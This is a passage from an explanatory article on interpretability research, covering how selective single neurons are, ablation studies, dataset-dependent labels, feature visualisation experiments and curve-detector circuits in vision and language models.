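Most of this advantage develops during training. In pairs of Pythia models trained from different starting weights, the average gap between original and rotated coordinates was 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 afterwards.

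De Varda and colleagues also trained a rotation to produce the best possible matches. It did much better than the original coordinates for every model, so they call the coordinates "partially canonical". Part of this second gap is expected, because a rotation trained on the labels can turn one of its axes into a classifier that uses every coordinate, which should beat the best single coordinate. They report that the original neurons of vision networks come much closer to the best rotation, which fits with the large effect of rotation on AlexNet.

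The case for single neurons in language models is stronger inside the transformer's MLP layers, which apply an activation function to each neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that these neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

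## Does a network depend on its most selective neurons?

A neuron can match a concept better than any random direction and still contribute nothing to the network's answers. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind tested whether the neurons that are easiest to interpret also matter most, and their results started a dispute.

### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience. For each neuron in an image classifier, they calculated

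selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. For example:

- Average of 9 for cats and 1 for the rest: (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8
- Average of 6 for cats and 4 for the rest: (6 − 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.2

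The index measures selectivity only for the classes that the network learns to label. A perfect detector of vertical edges would score close to 0 if every class of photograph contained about the same number of them. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features other than classes.

### Memorising networks and selective neurons

They studied three networks: a small fully connected one trained on MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. For some copies of each, they shuffled a share of the training labels, so the network could learn them only by memorising. They then set more and more randomly chosen neurons to zero and measured accuracy on the training pictures.

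Accuracy fell faster in the networks that had memorised random labels. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so random damage is more likely to hit something the network depends on. To test directions other than single neurons, they added random noise to all the neurons at once in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy again fell more in the networks that had memorised.

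The pattern also held among networks trained only on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, and the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. The networks differed in learning rate and random starting weights, so the learning rate may have affected both their accuracy and their robustness.

Next, they removed neurons one at a time from networks trained on correct labels and recorded how much the test loss (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) increased. If selective neurons matter more, the increase should correlate with selectivity. The rank correlation was only 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where more selective channels tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective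 ones.

In DeepMind's announcement, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) described the result as showing that "cat neurons" are no more important than "confusing" ones. This claim goes further than the experiment, because a neuron with a low selectivity index may be an understandable edge detector.

Part of the negative correlation may come from comparing neurons in different layers. Selectivity rises with depth, while ablation does more damage in early layers. Pooling the layers can therefore make selective neurons look unimportant even if they matter more within each layer, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found this pattern in small fully connected ReLU networks. They used a related measure of selectivity and removed neurons in groups. Within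 a layer, removing the most selective neurons generally did more damage than removing random ones.

Simpson's paradox cannot be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer separately. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. However, their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues got less clear results in networks trained with it.

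### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong place to look for the effect of a specialised neuron. If every class has the same number of test pictures, the overall drop is the average of the drops for the separate classes:

overall drop = (drop₁ + drop₂ + … + drop꜀) / C,

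where C is the number of classes. In a network with 365 classes, a neuron whose removal costs one class 23 percentage points and affects no others lowers overall accuracy by 23 / 365, or about 0.06 points.

Zhou and colleagues removed neurons from AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet or on 365 scene categories. Removing a bed detector from the scene-trained AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall detector lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points, but removing a single channel never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

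Picking the worst-hit of 365 categories exaggerates the damage, because some category will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues had a suitable control for this. They rotated the layer at random and removed the resulting directions one at a time, again recording the worst-hit category. The drops in accuracy were smaller than those from removing neurons.

They agreed with Morcos and colleagues that a neuron's selectivity does not predict a large drop in overall accuracy when it is removed. But the more selective the neuron was, the more accuracy tended to fall on the category most affected by its removal. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, accepted this relationship but called it relatively weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

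A neuron's label also helps to predict which category depends on it. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on neurons from three networks, using scores for how well each neuron matched various visual concepts. For 38.7% of neurons in two other networks, the classifier correctly predicted which of the 365 categories was hurt most by removing the neuron.

Removing a selective neuron can improve a network's overall performance. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) found 597 neurons in one layer of AlexNet that were more selective than the median and whose removal reduced the overall loss (*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*). Removing one of these neurons typically worsened performance on the category that activated it most and improved performance on the others. Kanda and colleagues had picked neurons whose removal helped overall,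 so the improvement on other categories is unsurprising. The damage to the neuron's own category is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it. When they removed many neurons at once, the network did best if it kept a mixture of selective and unselective ones.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested neurons in a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 scene categories. They removed each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer in turn, and ranked the channels by how much this hurt the network's recognition of ski resorts in the training pictures. The four most important channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed groups of channels and tested the network on new pictures, without retraining it.

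| Channels in the last convolutional layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (guessing: 50%) | Naming the category (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result for ski resorts was typical. When Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for every category, removing the 20 most important channels reduced average accuracy on that category to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

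They chose these channels for their importance, so the table does not show that interpretable channels matter more. But they also found that channels ranked among the four most important for many categories matched visual concepts better than channels that were important for one category or none. A snow detector, for example, could help with several kinds of scene. It would then have a lower class selectivity index than a channel that fired only for ski resorts, even if it detected snow perfectly.

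### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens to a network that learned its task with the neuron in place. It can't show whether the network had to develop selective neurons to begin with. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by making selectivity part of the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

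Training reduces this loss, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. The average covered every convolutional layer but not the output layer, whose neurons must be selective because each one stands for a class. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting.

| Network and training pictures | Reduction in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
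| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | Fell by about 1 point |

Leavitt and Morcos found that encouraging selectivity, even at the weakest level they tried, significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy. The strongest level reduced it to about 25%.

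A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest class selectivity. Discouraging selectivity in single neurons also lowered this maximum in every layer except the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In the other layers, therefore, the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations.

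In a blog post about this work, Meta AI (2020) asked whether selectivity is part of how a network works or only a by-product. It argued that if a network can recognise cats without cat neurons, researchers should not focus on cat neurons to understand networks. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) similarly suggests that selectivity may be a "red herring".

This conclusion does not follow from the experiment. The success of networks trained under the penalty shows that a network can work without class-selective neurons, but an ordinary network may still depend on its own cat neurons. The penalty also applied only to class selectivity, so the penalised networks may have kept interpretable detectors for features that many classes share, such as fur or wheels.

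Later work found that selectivity matters at the start of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks as they trained on ImageNet. Average selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data. Over the next few passes, it fell in the first three of the network's four blocks of layers but stayed high in the last.

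Ranadive and colleagues found that strongly penalising selectivity in the first three blocks from the start of training made the finished network significantly less accurate, but introducing the penalty after one or more passes through the training data made little difference. They concluded that selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a finished network are mostly left over from a stage of training when they were useful.

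The effect of their ablations also depended on the layer. In the first three blocks of the fully trained networks, removing the most selective channels did less damage than removing random ones, but in the last block it did more. The large drops that Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues found for particular categories also came from ablations in the last convolutional layers.

### Responding, being used and being replaceable

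The dispute conflated three questions: whether a neuron responds to one thing, whether the network uses it, and whether the network could work without it. The selectivity index addresses only the first, and only for classes. Whether the network uses a neuron depends on what later layers do with its activation. Even a neuron with an index of 1 has no effect if later layers multiply its activation by zero. Removing a neuron from a trained network tests whether the remaining neurons are enough for the network to work.

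Redundancy can make the answers differ. Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 10 for cats and 0 for everything else. The network adds them to get a score for "cat", and the score for the next most likely class is 8.

| Neurons left | Score for "cat" | Network's answer for a cat |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | Cat |
| A only | 10 | Cat |
| B only | 10 | Cat |
| Neither | 0 | Wrong |

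Both neurons respond only to cats, and the network uses both, since each supplies half of the score. But removing only one of them changes no answers. Anyone who tested them one at a time and looked only at accuracy would call both unimportant, although the network cannot recognise cats without at least one of them.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found redundancy of this kind in a small network trained on MNIST, with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer. They removed neurons 12 and 19 separately and then together. The network classified more than half of the sixes correctly after losing either neuron alone but misclassified them after losing both.

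Redundancy can also involve much larger groups. In one 500-neuron layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons before the network lost its ability to classify pictures, even though 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy. The sentiment neuron and the image generators' table neurons may be similar cases.

Removing an unselective neuron can lower a network's accuracy much more than removing a selective one. In Meyes and colleagues' network, removing neuron 12 alone lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and accuracy on four of the ten digits fell by more than 80 points each. Removing neuron 19, which mattered mainly for ones, lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. Ones make up about 11% of the test digits, so removing a neuron that affected only ones could not have lowered overall accuracy by much more than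 11 points, however essential the neuron was to recognising them.

Whether a network can do without a neuron also depends on how much the network is allowed to adapt. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the channels from one of the two most important layers of a VGG-19 network, then retrained it. After one pass through the training data, its accuracy was within a percentage point of the original. Retraining could therefore make up for the lost channels, even though the original network had been using them. Leavitt and Morcos's networks could adapt even more, because they trained under the penalty from the start.

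A more recent language-model experiment, reported in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), avoided two of the problems with the early ablations by removing neurons as a group and comparing them with others from the same layers. The researchers set 2,672 of the 36,864 MLP neurons in Pythia-160M to zero. This made the model's predictions much worse than removing the same number of other neurons from each layer. However, the researchers chose the 2,672 neurons because they recur across models, with close counterparts in a GPT-2 model, so the result does not show that selectivity itself makes a neuron important.

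## How can a neuron look more selective than it is?

Both sides of the ablation dispute relied on measures that can make a neuron look more selective than it is. Top-activating examples and synthetic images can mislead in the same way.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose that a dataset has 50,000 pictures, 50 of which show a lighthouse. A neuron fires for 90% of the lighthouses and for 1% of the other pictures. That makes 45 correct firings and about 500 false alarms. Precision, the share of firings that are correct, is therefore

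45 / (45 + 499.5) ≈ 8%.

The same neuron scores very well on other measures. The selectivity index below assumes that its activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% |
| Class selectivity index | 0.98 |
| Precision | 8% |
| IoU, counting whole pictures | 0.08 |

Precision and IoU take account of the 999 other pictures for every lighthouse, but the first four measures don't, because they use rates within each group. If lighthouses excite the neuron more strongly than anything else, its top 45 pictures will all show lighthouses, and anyone who looks only at those will miss the 500 false alarms.

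In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in a real network. They compared measures of selectivity on about 5,200 neurons from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. One measure, modelled on a 2014 test by Zhou and colleagues, was the largest share of a neuron's top 60 pictures that came from a single class. Zhou and colleagues had counted anything above 75% as a detector.

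One neuron scored 98% because 59 of the 60 pictures that activated it most showed Monarch butterflies. Its class selectivity index was 0.92. But the dataset contained 1,241 Monarch pictures, so the top 60 included only 5% of them, and 72 did not activate the neuron.

Lowering the threshold catches more Monarchs but also lets in more pictures of other things. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold with the largest gap between the hit rate and the false positive rate. They report that even with a gap of 0.82, over 99% of the pictures above the threshold showed something else. Fewer than two in every thousand pictures were Monarchs, so a false positive rate of just 10% would let in about 72,000 wrong ones. For every neuron they tested, at least 96% of the pictures above its best threshold were of the wrong class.

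The selectivity index can make a neuron look more selective than it is because it compares averages. An index of 0.92 means that pictures of Monarchs activated the neuron 24 times as strongly, on average, as other pictures did. But there were 580 times as many other pictures, so Monarchs accounted for only about 4% of the neuron's total activation.

When the threshold was raised until no false alarms remained, even the best neuron detected only 8% of its class. Gale and colleagues also examined the neurons with the highest Network Dissection scores for buses in three other networks. None reached 75% precision, and one had zero precision.

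They concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they accepted that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they suggested is that, at some threshold, the neuron makes more hits than either misses or false alarms. Their results show that "Monarch detector" is a bad label for the butterfly neuron. However, they tested it only against ImageNet's classes, so it could still be a good detector of something Monarchs often have, such as a wing pattern. A hidden neuron also doesn't have to identify a butterfly by itself, since later layers combine thousands of neurons.

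One remedy is to look at weaker activations too. For curve detectors, Olah and colleagues found that moderate activations generally came from less perfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle, which fits the label "curve detector". Weaker activations can also reveal a different meaning. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example, using pictures generated to activate one feature of a vision model to different degrees. The pictures that activated the feature most strongly all contained a tennis ball. Those that activated it less showed green surfaces and court markings, often with no clear ball.

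Some features seem to respond to a particular concept when their activation has nothing to do with meaning. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes sparse autoencoder features in a language model that have labels such as "monetary values and financial information" but reach their maximum only on the marker for the beginning of a text. Other labelled features were active on more than 90% of all tokens.

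### The same neuron in different texts

A neuron's label also depends on which dataset supplies the examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through the language model BERT. They recorded the final layer's 768 outputs for the marker at the start of each sentence and treated each output as a neuron.

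The top sentences for neuron 221 in a collection of Quora text were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who used only one of these collections could have labelled the neuron confidently, but each collection would have led to an unrelated label.

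To find out how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top-activating or random sentences. Two people judged each set.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number tested | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest activation of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

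Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ from one collection to the next. Second, BERT places similar sentences within a collection close together, so those at the far end of a direction often resemble each other even if the direction does not encode what they share. Third, some people see patterns very readily. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 23 in 40.

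Unusual sentences also took far more than their share of the top-ten places. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of those places. But the illusion persisted after the researchers removed these sentences.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. In any one collection, chance alone would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs, but between 23% and 30% of pairs showed one. Only 1.9% showed a steady trend in all four collections, though this is still far more than chance would produce in all four.

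The comparison with random directions is only limited evidence against neurons in general. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the output of BERT's final layer, where no activation function gives single coordinates a special role. In AlexNet, by contrast, a random rotation reduced the number of concepts that had a detector by 80%. The BERT samples were also small enough to miss a moderate difference between neurons and random directions. The warning about datasets does not depend on this comparison, and it applies to any neuron that researchers have examined on only one kind of input.

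*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less likely for neurons that promote one particular next token, because their effect on the output should be the same in any context. The top examples in that study came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, but a neuron could still respond most strongly in only one kind of text. Testing a label on more collections can reveal that it fits only some kinds of text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that whether the model uses the direction is a separate, causal question.

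### Can people predict a neuron from synthetic images?

Feature visualisation constructs an image that excites the neuron, which avoids having to choose a dataset. If the image shows what the neuron responds to, people who see it should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to a new photograph.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict the activations of InceptionV1 channels from example images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it as little as possible, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images and 92% when they were natural photographs. They also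 answered almost four seconds faster with the natural photographs.

In a second experiment, experts did no better than lay people, and natural examples again outperformed visualisations, by 91% to 72%. Channels picked for their attractive visualisations were not significantly easier to predict than randomly chosen ones. Borowski and colleagues acknowledged the obvious objection that natural examples have an advantage when the test pictures are also natural, but replied that visualisations are meant to explain how a network handles natural pictures.

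But supporters of feature visualisation also claim that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel strongly.

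| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Natural photographs, a mixture, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. A participant who saw no examples and always chose the copy in which the main object remained visible would have scored 63%. The two researchers who knew the experiment best scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, so lack of effort does not explain the result. However, the squares had a fixed size and may have covered only part of the relevant feature. Accuracy also ranged from below chance to very high across channels.

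Natural examples also have a serious limit. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of test on 767 neurons from nine vision models. Natural examples were more useful than synthetic images for every model, with accuracy around 80%. They then made the test harder for two of the models by using pictures from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead of those that activated it most. Accuracy fell sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic images.

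When photographs are ranked by how strongly they activate a neuron, one at the 99th percentile is still near the top, though in a collection of 1.3 million about 13,000 rank above it. People who had learned to recognise a neuron's top-ranked pictures often could not predict its response to pictures only slightly further down the list.

Gale and colleagues asked whether people saw a common object in 100 synthetic images made for the same AlexNet neuron. At least 80% of viewers said yes for fewer than 5% of neurons in the two hidden layers tested, and for 59% of neurons in the output layer. Even agreement among viewers could mislead. For one hidden neuron, everybody saw an object and the usual answer was "dogs", but the class with the highest selectivity index was "monitor". Viewers had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so the low figures do not rule out neurons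 that detect those.

### Visualisations unrelated to normal processing

A synthetic image may also excite a neuron by a route that photographs never use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this happened by design. Suppose that neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to doughnuts. They added a classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and combined the three as follows:

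B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C,

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Neuron A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. Doing this to every output neuron of InceptionV1 changed the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

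A second method, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that synthetic images usually activate neurons far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added units that stay inactive until activation exceeds the natural range. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 channels nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

These networks prove that a visualisation can be unrelated to a neuron's normal behaviour, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They made synthetic images for its output neurons, whose classes are known, and compared the activations these images produced in earlier layers with those produced by photographs. On their scale, 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs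 of the same class. Synthetic images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, so the activations for a synthetic cat were no more like those for cat photographs than the activations for aeroplane photographs were. Similarity rose only in the last third.

The test by Geirhos and colleagues shows that an image can look right to people while most of the network processes it quite differently from a photograph. It does not establish their broader conclusion that feature visualisation fails to explain how networks process natural images. Synthetic images have odd colours and repeated fragments, which would lower the similarity of a whole layer even if the few neurons that matter for "cat" responded normally. The test also covered only output neurons, so it leaves open whether a visualisation of an early curve detector is reliable.

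They also proved a general limit. Someone who knows only a neuron's highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and the images that produce them can always guess the midpoint for a new image. The error is then at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2.

No method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because another network could have the same extremes and behave differently everywhere else. This is the worst case, and real neurons may be far more predictable. The few photographs that activate a neuron most show only one extreme, so they can't guarantee a smaller error either.

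Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and combining it with other methods. Olah and colleagues had already argued for combining it with dataset examples.

### Objects and their textures

Even a neuron with few false alarms may respond to something other than the object in its label. A fur detector, for instance, will have dogs among its top examples and a high selectivity index for dogs, and removing it may damage the network's recognition of dogs. Only unusual pictures distinguish it from a dog detector:

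| Picture | Would a dog detector fire? | Would a fur detector fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary photograph of a car | No | No |
| Bronze statue of a dog | Yes | No |
| Close-up of a fur coat | No | Yes |

This is a reasonable worry for networks trained on ImageNet. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. A ResNet-50 shown a cat with an elephant's skin gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. People mostly go by shape. The same architecture learned to rely on shape when trained on a stylised version of ImageNet, so the texture bias comes at least partly from the data.

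This experiment measured the network's answers rather than the responses of single neurons, so a network that prefers texture overall could still contain neurons that respond to shape. Olah and colleagues describe some in InceptionV1, where one group of neurons responds to dog heads facing left, another responds to dog heads facing right, and the two groups inhibit each other. Other neurons respond to a head joined to a neck, and their weights favour inputs with the head on the correct side. This arrangement would serve no purpose in a neuron that only measured the amount of fur.

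Olah and colleagues noted that people who disagree about meaningful neurons lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". But researchers can test the distinction by changing an object's texture while keeping its shape, scrambling its shape while keeping its texture, and recording the neuron's response to each.

### Checks in current practice

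Researchers now often use language models to label neurons and sparse autoencoder features, and then to score the labels. The old errors can still affect these scores. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures and found that the rarity of concepts explained most of the failures. Nearly every measure could detect an overly broad label when the concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, but many could not when the concept was rare.

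The choice of test inputs matters as much as the formula. A common procedure takes half the inputs from those that activate the neuron most and picks the other half at random. Correlation passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on representative inputs, but with this procedure it failed to detect overly broad labels, because a few dozen random inputs may include none that contradict the label. They recommend measures that handle rare concepts, such as correlation and the F1 score (which combines precision with the hit rate). They also recommend using separate data for writing a label and testing it.

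Using more examples also helps. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* used an AI judge, which saw between two and 50 top pictures for each neuron. As the judge saw more pictures, it considered fewer neurons to have a single meaning, and the rate began to settle at around 20 pictures. The judge also predicted which of ten new pictures would activate a neuron, a task much like the one Borowski and colleagues gave people.

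Some recent studies address the dependence on datasets. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares features active in all four of its text collections and finds that choices in the labelling procedure account for most of the variation in scores. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes that researchers state exactly which population of inputs they are testing and report the whole distribution of a neuron's activations on it. A few handwritten prompts implicitly fix too many details, while a sample of ordinary text leaves too many uncontrolled.

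A score can even be high without depending on the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied a test called fuzzing on Neuronpedia, a public website for model features. In this test, a language model reads a feature's label and some short texts with certain tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. But the software that prepared the texts usually marked more tokens when the feature was inactive (3.6 on average) than when it was active (1.9), so the model could often tell the two cases apart by counting marked tokens, without using the label.

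A simple rule that counted the marks, and used the known number of marks in the inactive texts, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels. A version that did not use this number still scored 90.2% on 500 further features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best score possible without the label, and repeating the test with shuffled labels. On texts prepared without these clues, one model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when the model was given the real labels, and 0.01 when it was given shuffled ones. The labels therefore contained some information, but the original scores could not show how much. Chen did not find that the clues changed which features ranked highest, so published comparisons between features may still be sound.

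## What evidence can show that a neuron detects one thing?

Every method of labelling neurons can mislead in its own way. Olah and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used seven kinds of evidence to study one small family of neurons in InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves. Most researchers agreed that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they detect ears or faces, so curves were a modest step beyond what was widely accepted. Curves are also easy to draw, so the team could make as many test pictures as it needed.

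### Ten neurons for curves

The curve detectors are ten channels in an early layer called mixed3b. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each one responds most strongly to curves at a particular angle.

When the team optimised images to excite these neurons, the results were always curves, even when the optimisation also favoured differences between the images. This is evidence that the neurons respond to curves themselves, rather than to something that tends to appear with curves in photographs. It also makes it unlikely that the neurons respond equally strongly to a second pattern, as the cat-and-car neuron does. It does not show whether the neurons respond to curves in ordinary photographs.

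To check this, the team sampled photographs across the full activation range of one curve detector, neuron 379. One member sorted more than 800 of them, without seeing the activations, into good curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off the neuron's preferred angle, and photographs with no curve. When the neuron fired strongly, the photograph reliably contained a curve at the preferred angle.

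But strong firing is rare. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. The team therefore calculated how much of its total activation came from each group of pictures:

share(c) = Σₐ a · p(a) · P(c | a) / Σₐ a · p(a),

where a is a level of activation, p(a) is how often it occurs, and P(c | a) is the share of pictures at that level that belong to group c. Good and imperfect curves together accounted for 55%. For the butterfly neuron that Gale and colleagues studied in AlexNet, the equivalent figure for Monarchs was about 4%, although part of this difference arises because curves are far more common than Monarchs.

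The other 45% came from pictures in which the labeller had seen no suitable curve. The team then examined which neurons in the previous layer had caused the activation, and found that many of these pictures contained faint curves. They made this second check knowing what they expected to find, so it is weaker evidence than the blind labels.

Many of the photographs that most excited neuron 379 showed clocks, so drawings were useful for ruling out a clock detector, which photographs alone could not do. Simple drawn curves raised the neuron's activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference. Straight lines and sharp corners had much weaker effects, and rounding off a corner made the neuron respond more strongly. The neuron therefore responds to curvature, not just to any edge at the right angle. It is also fragile, because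 barely visible changes to a drawing could shift its activation by several standard deviations.

The team also rotated photographs that excited one detector. As its response faded, the detector for the next angle responded more strongly. This shows that the neurons respond to rotated versions of one pattern, because the response would not shift from neuron to neuron in this way if ten neurons detected ten different curved objects. The team's own measurements showed two large gaps and some smaller ones in the angles the family covers, although Olah and colleagues wrote that it covers all 360 degrees. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, help to fill the gaps.

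### Reading the weights and rewriting them

All four tests depend on the pictures chosen for them, so they could miss something that activates the neuron if nobody thought to test it. The weights, however, determine the neuron's response to every possible picture. A curve detector has one weight for each channel of the previous layer at each position in a 5-by-5 grid.

The previous layer contains line detectors and simpler curve detectors. The weights from a simpler detector for the same angle form an arc of positive numbers across the grid, so short pieces of curve excite the neuron when they lie along a longer curve. The weights from detectors for the opposite angle are negative along the same arc. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second pattern that would make the neuron fire. However, they did not understand the role of many small weights, which can add up.

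A neuron's connections to the next layer are also evidence of what it detects. Curve detectors mainly feed neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, with the curves arranged as each shape requires. If the network used curve detectors as a sign of something else, such as fur, their strongest connections should lead to neurons for fur.

The last test was to build curve detectors without copying any learned weights. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, working up from edges through lines to curves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these artificial neurons with the learned ones in InceptionV1 on drawn curves, and found similar responses across a range of radii and angles. The hand-written network has around 50,000 parameters and handles colours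 and textures less well than InceptionV1.

This shows that the team's description of the weights works in practice, but not that the natural neurons detect only curves. An artificial neuron built only to detect curves would match a natural one on drawings of curves even if the natural one also responded to something unrelated.

### A feature that nobody had predicted

Researchers may be too ready to find features they expect, such as curves. This bias is less of a concern for a feature that nobody expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes 15 such neurons in mixed3a, the layer before the curve detectors. Each fires when one side of a line has fine detail (a high spatial frequency) and the other has smooth or blurred texture (a low frequency).

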